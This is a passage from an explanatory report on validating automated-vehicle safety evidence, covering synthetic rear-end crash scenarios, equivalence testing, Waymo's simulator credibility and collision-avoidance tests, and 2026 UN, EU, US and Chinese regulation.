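The researchers then split the weighted crashes into six groups, for example by whether the lead vehicle was standing still at the start and whether the following driver braked. They fitted fairly simple probability distributions to each group and drew new values from them. To build complete scenarios, they paired lead-vehicle speeds with starting conditions in which the lead vehicle's initial speed and hardest braking were similar. They drew the three remaining behaviour parameters from separate distributions, because no source showed how these varied with the rest.

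Many combinations produced no crash, or one at the wrong time, so the researchers kept simulating until they had 5,000 crashes within 0.2 seconds of the five-second mark. Keeping only these crashes changed the mix of scenarios again, so they corrected it by iterative proportional fitting. This method adjusts the weights until one parameter has the right distribution, then does the same for the next. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the earlier ones, so a program repeats the cycle and keeps the best set of weights. These weights make each parameter match a target distribution, whereas importance weights correct for a known change in how often events occur.

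The finished set includes crashes in which the lead vehicle's delta-v reached 13.8 m/s. The highest value in the SHRP2 data was 7.4 m/s.

### What the 61 tests showed

The researchers compared the 5,000 crashes with their targets using 61 Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests. Each test compares the share of crashes at or below each value in the two sets and finds the largest difference. It then estimates how likely a difference at least that large would be if both sets came from the same distribution.

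Two of the 61 tests showed a significant difference at the 5% level. About three would be expected by chance even if all the distributions matched, but these two differences have a physical explanation. The model of the following driver cannot accelerate as hard as some real drivers. When both vehicles were stationary at the start, the simulated driver often did not set off unless there was plenty of room ahead, so the set contains too few crashes that started with a small gap. In a group that makes up 16% of the crashes, the curves for this gap differed by as much as 50 percentage points, which chance is unlikely to explain.

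The other 59 results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers chose weights that made many of the same gaps small. The delta-v check is more independent, because they calculated delta-v from each simulated collision and did not use it to set the final weights. The largest delta-v gap was 12 points, which was not significant because there were only 130 reference crashes.

A test can fail to find a difference because the two sets are similar or because there are too few data. In the simplest version of the test, without weights, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about:

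1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

Here n and m are the numbers of crashes in the two sets. With 5,000 generated crashes and 50 real ones, the gap has to exceed 19 points to be significant. With 5,000 real crashes, a gap of 3 points is enough. A researcher could therefore make a poor set pass by comparing it with fewer real crashes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a non-significant result does not prove that two distributions are the same.

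### Testing for similarity

Equivalence testing requires evidence that two sets are similar. The tester first sets a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026), a paper on simulating people's responses, sets this margin in advance according to how the results will be used. The tester then usually calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and accepts the sets as equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin.

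An example in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) compares 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios with 45 in 2,000 simulated ones. The rates are 3.4% and 2.25%, and the margin is 2 percentage points. The probability that the true difference lies within the margin is 83%, below the required 95%. Yet an ordinary test would find no significant difference between the rates. Ten times as much data with the same rates would reverse both results:

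| | Original data | Ten times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in rates | 1.15 points | 1.15 points |
| Ordinary test at the 5% level | Not significant | Significant |
| 90% interval for the difference | −0.3 to 2.6 points | 0.7 to 1.6 points |
| Equivalent within 2 points | Not shown | Yes |

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that is rejected only if the data give enough evidence against it. An ordinary test assumes that there is no difference. An equivalence test assumes that the difference is at least as large as the margin, as both *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) and *Multiple testing* (2026) explain. One sentence in Wu's doctoral thesis reverses this by calling equivalence the null hypothesis. If it were, a small sample would make the test easier to pass, as it does when an ordinary test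 is used to show similarity. The mistake does not affect Wu's method, which requires evidence of similarity.

That method uses a region of practical equivalence, the range of differences too small to matter for the intended purpose. The tester fits probability distributions to the reference set and the generated set. Because limited data leave those distributions uncertain, a program draws many plausible versions of each and calculates the difference between each pair. The tester then finds the shortest interval that contains 95% of these differences. The two sets count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the region.

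### Giving more weight to dangerous differences

The tester still has to choose which difference to measure. The largest gap between two curves does not show whether the error affects dangerous situations or harmless ones. For example, when testing an emergency brake, having too few cases in which the driver brakes with one second left before a collision matters much more than having too few with eight seconds left.

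Wu, Sander and colleagues, in *Practical validation of synthetic pre-crash scenarios*, address this by dividing a measure such as time to collision into bins. Each bin contains the same share of the reference set. To decide how much each bin matters, they rerun the reference crashes with the system under test and look at the outcomes, such as the remaining injury risk. They then calculate two statistics:

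largest weighted change = highest value, over all bins, of weight × |change in share| / reference share

total weighted change = sum, over all bins, of weight × |change in share|

The largest weighted change shows whether any one bin has a serious error, and the total shows whether smaller errors are spread across many bins. In the researchers' demonstration, a bin with an average 2% risk of at least moderate injury has a weight of 1. For such a bin, they accept a relative change of 10% or an absolute change of 5 percentage points, so the limits for the two statistics are 0.10 and 0.05.

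As an invented example, take five bins that each contain 20% of the reference set, from the most urgent situations in bin 1 to the least urgent in bin 5. Their weights are 3, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Ignoring uncertainty, moving two percentage points between neighbouring bins gives:

| Change in the generated set | Largest weighted change | Total weighted change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two points move from bin 1 to bin 2 | 3 × 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.02 × (3 + 1.5) = 0.09 | Fails both limits |
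| Two points move from bin 5 to bin 4 | 0.5 × 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.05 | 0.02 × (0.25 + 0.5) = 0.015 | Passes both limits |

The largest gap between the cumulative curves at the bin boundaries is two points in both cases, so a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test based on these bins would give the same result for both errors.

The two statistics do not show the direction of a change. Removing urgent situations may make a system look safer, and adding the same number may make it look more dangerous, but both errors can get the same score. The tester has to look at the bins to tell them apart.

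The limits can also require more crash data than researchers have. If a bin has a 20% share and a weight of 1, a limit of 0.10 allows the share to vary between 18% and 22%. Estimating it that precisely by counting takes about 1,500 crashes. With a weight of 3, the share has to stay between 19.3% and 20.7%, and estimating it takes almost 14,000. Fitting a smooth distribution reduces the number needed, but the estimate then depends on whether that distribution is right.

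### The comparison with 866 German crashes

Wu, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Equivalence Testing and Its Application in Synthetic Pre-Crash Scenario Validation*, had already tried equivalence testing with simpler statistics. They compared 866 reconstructed crashes from GIDAS with the 5,000 generated ones on four measures, one of which, no-return time, describes how urgent the situation is:

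| Measure | Significant difference | Practically equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle's delta-v | No | No |
| No-return time | Yes | No |
| Lead vehicle's hardest braking | Yes | Yes |
| Following vehicle's hardest braking | Yes | No |

Delta-v passed the significance test but failed the equivalence test, while the lead vehicle's braking did the opposite. Under the chosen equivalence limits, an engineer relying on significance tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both. But the researchers chose these limits to show the contrast between the two kinds of test, not to decide whether a set of scenarios was good enough for safety work.

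The comparison used the 5,000 generated crashes as the reference and tested whether the German crashes resembled them, so it does not validate the generated set. A difference was to be expected, since GIDAS covers only crashes with injuries, in another country. An independent check would compare the generated set with American crashes of all severities that nobody had used to build it. Such crashes are scarce, which is why the researchers generated a set.

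### The limits of a rear-end model

The method has so far produced only rear-end crashes between two vehicles that do not steer. Wu attributes this to the data, which lacked reliable enough records of steering, lane changes, weather or road layout. Rear-end collisions made up about 28% of reported American crashes in 2020, so even a perfect set of rear-end scenarios would leave out most reported crashes.

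Every scenario in the set ends in a crash if a person is driving the following vehicle. Like crash records, the set therefore cannot show how often a system would brake unnecessarily or cause new crashes.

The model also assumes that the lead driver's behaviour hardly depends on the vehicle behind. This is reasonable for most human drivers, but Cruise's cars sometimes braked hard because someone was approaching quickly from behind. The generated set cannot represent that failure, even if it closely matches human crashes.

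### Human crashes as the standard

A close match with human crash records cannot confirm how often automation-specific failures will happen, because those records contain few or none of them. Comparison with the records can even make an accurate generator look wrong. Suppose unnecessary braking by automated cars will start 10% of a future fleet's rear-end crashes, while unnecessary braking by human drivers starts 1% of theirs. A generator that correctly predicted the 10% would appear to be nine percentage points too high. If its developers reweighted the scenarios to match human records, they would reduce these crashes to a tenth of their correct share.

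Crash reports from automated vehicles could provide a better standard, but there are still few for any one type of failure, and they soon go out of date.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by checking scenarios against the situations a vehicle will meet instead of against crashes. Recordings of ordinary driving can show how often lanes are closed, how far apart the cones are and how often school buses stop. Developers can then measure the software's failure rate by running it in a representative sample of those situations. For example, if a fleet passes 10,000 closed lanes a month and the software enters one in 2,000, they should expect about five entries a month. This estimate doesn't require human crash records, but it does require recordings of the details that make the software fail. In Phoenix, a count of towed vehicles would not have helped Waymo estimate its risk unless the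 company had also recorded which way the vehicles were facing.

Recordings of human traffic also do not show how people behave around automated cars. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for NeuralNDE. A driver behind a driverless taxi may leave more room because it brakes unpredictably, or overtake it because it is slow, and these habits may change as people get used to such cars.

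## From simulated results to a decision to deploy

Simulated results can support a decision to deploy only if the vehicle behaves in the simulator much as it would on the road, which engineers call simulator credibility. A developer also needs a pass mark, and in some countries an authority must accept the evidence before the vehicle can go on sale.

### The same test on a track and in simulation

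To check whether a simulator is credible, engineers run the same software through the same scenario on a test track and in the simulator. Kusano and colleagues describe how Waymo does this with about 70 scenarios each time it prepares to start a driverless service. Soft dummies stand in for pedestrians and cyclists. A test driver sits behind the wheel but leaves the software in control, even if the car is about to hit a dummy.

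Waymo sets two conditions for the simulator. It has to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests, and in most runs the simulated car has to be level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment. A car that is further ahead has usually braked later, so both conditions favour a simulator that exaggerates the danger. The second can mislead if the car is about to pass in front of a pedestrian, because being further ahead then makes a collision less likely.

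Kusano and colleagues conclude that the simulator gives a conservative estimate of the number of collisions. But similar totals can hide disagreement about individual scenarios. Suppose 70 paired runs turned out like this:

| | Collision on the track | No collision on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Collision in simulation | 1 | 5 |
| No collision in simulation | 4 | 60 |

The simulator meets the first condition, with six collisions in simulation and five on the track, but it missed four of the five track collisions. A developer who relied on simulation would not know about those four. The five collisions that occurred only in simulation are less dangerous, but engineers may waste time on faults that the real car does not have. The paper does not report how often the two settings disagreed.

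Even with perfect agreement in 70 runs, the simulator could still miss a collision in up to 3/70, or 4.3%, of similar scenarios, by the formula used for road miles. The method also works only with soft targets, while more than half of the scenarios in Waymo's main test set involve another vehicle. The evidence of credibility is less direct for those scenarios.

### Sensors, brakes and timing

Small errors in the simulator can turn a crash into a safe stop. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s when a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead. In simulation, the car starts braking after 0.3 seconds and slows at 8 m/s². The real car might differ in several ways:

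| Difference on the track | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6 m | Stops with 1.4 m to spare |
| Perception recognises the pedestrian 0.1 s later | 20.1 m | Touches the pedestrian |
| The brakes achieve only 7 m/s² | 20.6 m | Hits the pedestrian |
| The software takes 0.05 s longer to compute | 19.3 m | Stops with 0.7 m to spare |
| All three | 22.8 m | Hits the pedestrian at 6.3 m/s |

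To reduce sensor errors, Waymo builds most of these simulations from data its sensors recorded on a track. Engineers can then change the position or speed of the other road users, so the software faces an emergency even though the people on the track drove safely. Waymo generates the sensor data for situations that are too fast or impractical to stage, such as a conflict with a light-rail train, and tries to match the range, field of view and noise of its real sensors. Kusano and colleagues expect heavy lorries on highways to need more generated data, because soft dummy vehicles cannot reproduce every speed and sideways movement.

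The simulation must also be corrected for timing. In the car, the software's modules run independently, and new sensor data keep arriving while they compute. The simulator does not run in real time, so without a correction each module could finish before the next data arrived. Waymo therefore delays each module by its 95th-percentile running time on the road, which is longer than the module needs 19 times out of 20.

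Setting the simulated delay at the 95th percentile of the real delays makes the simulated car slower to react than the real one most of the time, but leaves out the longest delays. A module that runs ten times a second will exceed its 95th percentile about once every two seconds. Long delays may be more common in crowded scenes, where the software has more objects to process.

Track comparisons measure the combined effect of all these errors, so engineers need further tests to separate them. For example, they can compare simulated and measured braking without involving perception, or measure delays by feeding recorded sensor data to the software on the car's computer. Waymo tests its hardware in separate programmes because including it in every simulation would make the evaluation too slow. The company aims to finish the evaluation within several weeks of choosing a release.

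### Waymo's Collision Avoidance Testing

Collision Avoidance Testing covers urgent conflicts that another road user starts. Its scenarios draw on crashes involving human drivers, Waymo's own driving and engineers' knowledge. For its launch in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo started with the scenarios it had used in suburban Chandler. It dropped those that did not apply, such as conflicts at roundabouts, and looked for dangers that would be more common in a dense city.

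Recordings from test cars showed eight to nine times as many pedestrians in San Francisco as in Chandler. Groups of more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times as likely, and riders of scooters and skateboards passed close by at speed 17 times as often. Engineers did not need a prior crash to add scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks away from a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk, or somebody jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

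The final set had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo sorted them into 35 groups by the type of conflict and the other road user involved. In each group, it compared its software with a model of a sober driver who is watching the conflict. The same attentive driver model removed 84% of the serious-injury risk in the Chandler reconstructions.

The model's response time depends on how quickly the surprising event unfolds:

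response time = intercept + slope × time the event takes to unfold

A driver responds sooner to a car that swerves across in half a second than to one that drifts over in two seconds. Waymo estimated this relationship from recordings of real drivers and can make the test stricter by lowering the intercept. At 10 m/s, lowering the intercept by 0.2 seconds makes the model start braking 2 m earlier. Waymo uses a lower intercept for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles, but the paper gives neither value, so an outsider cannot judge how strict the test is.

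Once the model responds, Waymo simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best outcome. The model therefore has two advantages over any real driver, who has to choose without knowing how each attempt would end and doesn't watch the road all the time.

To pass, the software must do at least as well as the model in every group, across all vehicle conflicts, and across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo counts both collisions and serious-injury events. A collision is a serious-injury event if the predicted chance of a serious injury is at least 5% for a collision between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

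A group of scenarios is useful only if a slower driver would do worse in it. Scenarios cannot separate good software from mediocre software if they are so easy that the model avoids every crash whether it responds after 0.8 or 1.2 seconds, or so hard that it always crashes. Waymo therefore varies the model's response time and adds scenarios to any group in which the collision rate does not change significantly.

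### What the result shows

The software passed on both measures. Kusano and colleagues do not report how many collisions it had in each group or how narrowly it passed. When Waymo ran the evaluation about ten times with the same software, the number of collisions in a group usually changed by no more than 1.5% of the group's scenarios, which is five or six collisions in an average group of about 370 scenarios. A group that passed by only two collisions might have failed in another run.

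Software can also pass a group of scenarios despite crashing in some where the model did not. Suppose the model crashes in 20 of 370 scenarios and the software in 18. The software passes, even if the model avoided ten of those 18 crashes. Kusano and colleagues argue that beating the model in every scenario is impractical because the model's manoeuvre is chosen with hindsight. That justifies comparing results by group, but the ten crashes may still share a cause worth fixing.

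The model is not a fixed standard, because its result can change with the software. In one group with pedestrians crossing, a new release had more simulated collisions than the previous one because it braked earlier and harder instead of passing close by. The change in braking also changed when the model began to respond, and the model had more collisions too. The software's collision count relative to the model's rose by only one, so Waymo judged the release acceptable. The explanation is reasonable, but this kind of comparison can hide mistakes that affect both the software and the model. If the software approaches a hidden crossing too fast and the model starts at the same speed, both may hit the pedestrian, and the comparison will not reveal the mistake.

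The collision count excludes impacts that affect only the rear of Waymo's car and those that happen while it is stationary, although rear impacts can still count as serious-injury events. Waymo also does not estimate whether an emergency stop would cause another driver to crash. The test would therefore exclude Autoware's crash in TeraSim, in which Autoware braked to a stop after another vehicle cut in and was slow to pull away. The test also excludes sensor failures.

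The largest omission from Collision Avoidance Testing is conflicts that the automated vehicle starts. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes and past school buses when no other road user had done anything surprising, so even a perfect test result would provide little evidence about those faults. Waymo looks for other failures with hazard analysis and with simulated deployments, in which new software drives through recorded trips.

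The result also does not give a crash rate, because Waymo does not weight the scenarios by how often they occur. Waymo's later crash reports include crash rates, but these reflect all its safety work and later software, so they cannot show how well this test predicted performance on the road.

### "Competent and careful" drivers

Regulators also use driver models to decide which crashes a system should avoid. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and hand control back to the driver when necessary. According to the text on Lexploria, a legal website, the system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* says the regulation provides two models to separate preventable from unpreventable crashes in three kinds of motorway event.

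Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman tested whether these models behave like the competent and careful drivers they are meant to represent. They took near-crashes in which another car had cut in, and simulated what would have happened if each model had been driving. One model generally responded later than the human drivers, and the other much earlier.

Either error can change the verdict on an automated vehicle. In the cut-in described at the start, the gap is 20 m and closes at 10 m/s. A car that can slow at 8 m/s² needs 6.25 m to match the other car's speed, so it has to start braking within about 1.4 seconds. With a gap of 12 m, it has less than 0.6 seconds. With invented response times, the results would be:

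| Driver | Gap of 20 m | Gap of 12 m |
|---|---|---|
| Early model, responds after 0.3 s | Avoids the crash | Avoids the crash |
| Careful person, responds after 1 s | Avoids the crash | Crashes |
| Late model, responds after 1.6 s | Crashes | Crashes |

A regulator using the late model would excuse an automated vehicle that crashed with a 20 m gap, even though a careful person would have avoided the crash. Under the early model, the vehicle would be expected to avoid a crash with a 12 m gap, which no careful person could do. Society may want to hold software to that higher standard, but the standard would then no longer describe a "competent and careful human driver".

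The study is itself limited by its use of near-crashes, which exclude drivers who responded too late and crashed, as well as those who slowed so early that the situation never became critical. The drivers in the comparison may therefore not represent careful drivers in general. Olleja recommends validating regulatory models with several types of data.

### ISO 34502 and the new UN rules

ISO 34502, published in 2022, sets out a process for scenario-based testing that builds on ISO 21448. It divides the driving task into perception, judgement and control, and links each to the physics that can make it fail. Engineers might therefore look for reflections that interfere with a sensor, a cut-in that leaves little time to plan, and a wet road on which the car cannot carry out its plan.

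Under the standard, a developer can set a safety target either as a maximum rate of hazardous behaviour, such as once in a given number of hours, or as a requirement that the system prevent any crash that a competent and careful driver would prevent. A maximum rate covers the total risk, but a system can meet it despite a serious weakness in one situation. Comparing the system with a model of such a driver reveals these weaknesses, but not how often they matter. Waymo combines features of both approaches by comparing its software with a driver model across groups of scenarios.

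In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved two texts with closely matching technical requirements for automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a regulation-tracking website, reports that 12 members, including China, the EU and the US, voted on 24 June to establish a global technical regulation. The regulation does not bind manufacturers directly, because each member decides whether and how to adopt it in national law.

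The other text, UN Regulation 185, belongs to an agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News (2026) reported in June that it would take effect in about a month, but an official United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gives a January date.

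Under the new UN rules, a manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, supported by evidence from simulation, tracks and roads. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's summary of the draft, the global text contains no numerical performance limits. Authorities assess whether the simulations are credible and may ask for demonstrations or more tests. A late amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain.

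This flexibility suits systems that work in very different places, but it leaves much to the assessor's judgment. Regulators are still writing the guidance that should make decisions consistent. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest likely date for adopting that guidance. One proposal would have manufacturers explain how they determine the level of a competent and careful driver. If manufacturers may choose their own driver model, two companies could meet the same requirement with different response times.

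There is also no agreement yet on how accurate simulators must be. In May 2026, a UN workshop on wider use of virtual tests in vehicle regulation listed uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the points still to be agreed (GlobalAutoRegs, *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, 2026).

### The EU, the United States and China

In the EU, an authority has to approve a vehicle type before it goes on sale. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lists tests for fully automated vehicles, including a cut-in and a lane change that reveals a stationary obstacle. One test checks that the vehicle does not brake hard for an object it could safely drive over. The regulation also contains principles for assessing the credibility of simulations.

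In March 2026 the EU lifted its limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of fully automated vehicle, but only for automated valet parking. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) caps the speed of these systems at 30 km/h and requires them to avoid colliding with anything that crosses or blocks their path in the direction of travel. This requirement is simpler than asking which collisions a careful driver could have prevented, and it is more realistic at parking speeds. The tests include placing the smallest person the system can detect, or a stand-in, behind a curve or just after a ramp. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and can request more scenarios.

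American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and as of March 2026 the country had no federal regulation specifically for automated driving systems, according to Sidley. Federal vehicle standards have to be specific and objective, which fits poorly with a safety case that each company writes for itself. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that in July the government was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

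China's approach is more prescriptive. By late June 2026, it had drafted a mandatory national standard that was awaiting approval. Qianlong's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) reports that the standard covers the core of the UN text and adds more detailed requirements, including a uniform set of test scenarios.

A uniform set of test scenarios makes vehicles easier to compare, but developers can tune their software to it. DGITM (2025), a directorate of the French transport ministry, warns that a finite list could work against the aim of covering as many situations as possible, so its own list contains only broad descriptions in words. DGITM (2023) recommends including foreseeable unsafe behaviour by other road users, such as driving the wrong way, but accepts that a system cannot avoid every resulting collision.

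### Risk outside the tested scenarios

However strict the pass mark is, it applies only to the scenarios in the test. Suppose a set covers 98% of the conflicts a vehicle will meet, and the vehicle fails in 0.1% of them. In the other 2% it fails one time in ten. The overall failure rate is:

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00298, or about 0.3%

Two thirds of the failures come from conflicts outside the set. The tester measures only the 0.1% failure rate inside the set, and would need other evidence to estimate what share of conflicts fall outside it and how often the vehicle fails in them. Running more variations of the same scenarios would make the 0.1% more precise but would not improve the other two estimates.

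Road tests can help estimate how much a set of test scenarios is missing. Before its launch in San Francisco and Phoenix, Waymo simulated what would have happened if test drivers had not taken over. Kusano and colleagues examined 419 simulated collisions in which another road user had started the conflict. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of them, or 25%. In 46 of those 106, a vehicle had left a parking space or driveway in an unfamiliar way.

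Waymo added scenarios for the missing events, but that does not bring the missing share to zero. Statisticians can estimate the share still missing by counting the kinds of event that appeared only once, a method called Good–Turing estimation. If 40 of the 106 events had each been the only one of its kind, the chance that the next such event would be of a new kind would be about 40/419, or 9.5%. The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide events into kinds, and it applies only to the roads and conditions in which the test cars drove.

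When an event is new, Waymo adds a set of scenarios that represent it, not just an exact copy. It may also add more variations of an event it already covers. Once a service is driverless, there is no test driver to take over when something looks wrong, so the developer depends on its own monitoring and on reports from the police, passengers and others to find such events. The driving software may not detect its own mistakes, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

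The UN rules require such monitoring. Manufacturers must investigate and report safety-relevant events and use them to update their hazard analysis, but they do not necessarily have to change the vehicle after each one. A proposal for the guidance document, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would base decisions about what to address on the consequences of the event and the effects of a change. Those effects matter because a repair can introduce a new fault.

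After developers fix a fault, passing the scenario that exposed it is weaker evidence of safety, because they worked on the software until it passed. Passing variations that the developers did not use is stronger evidence. An approval authority can supply these variations by choosing its own scenarios, as the EU's valet-parking rules allow.
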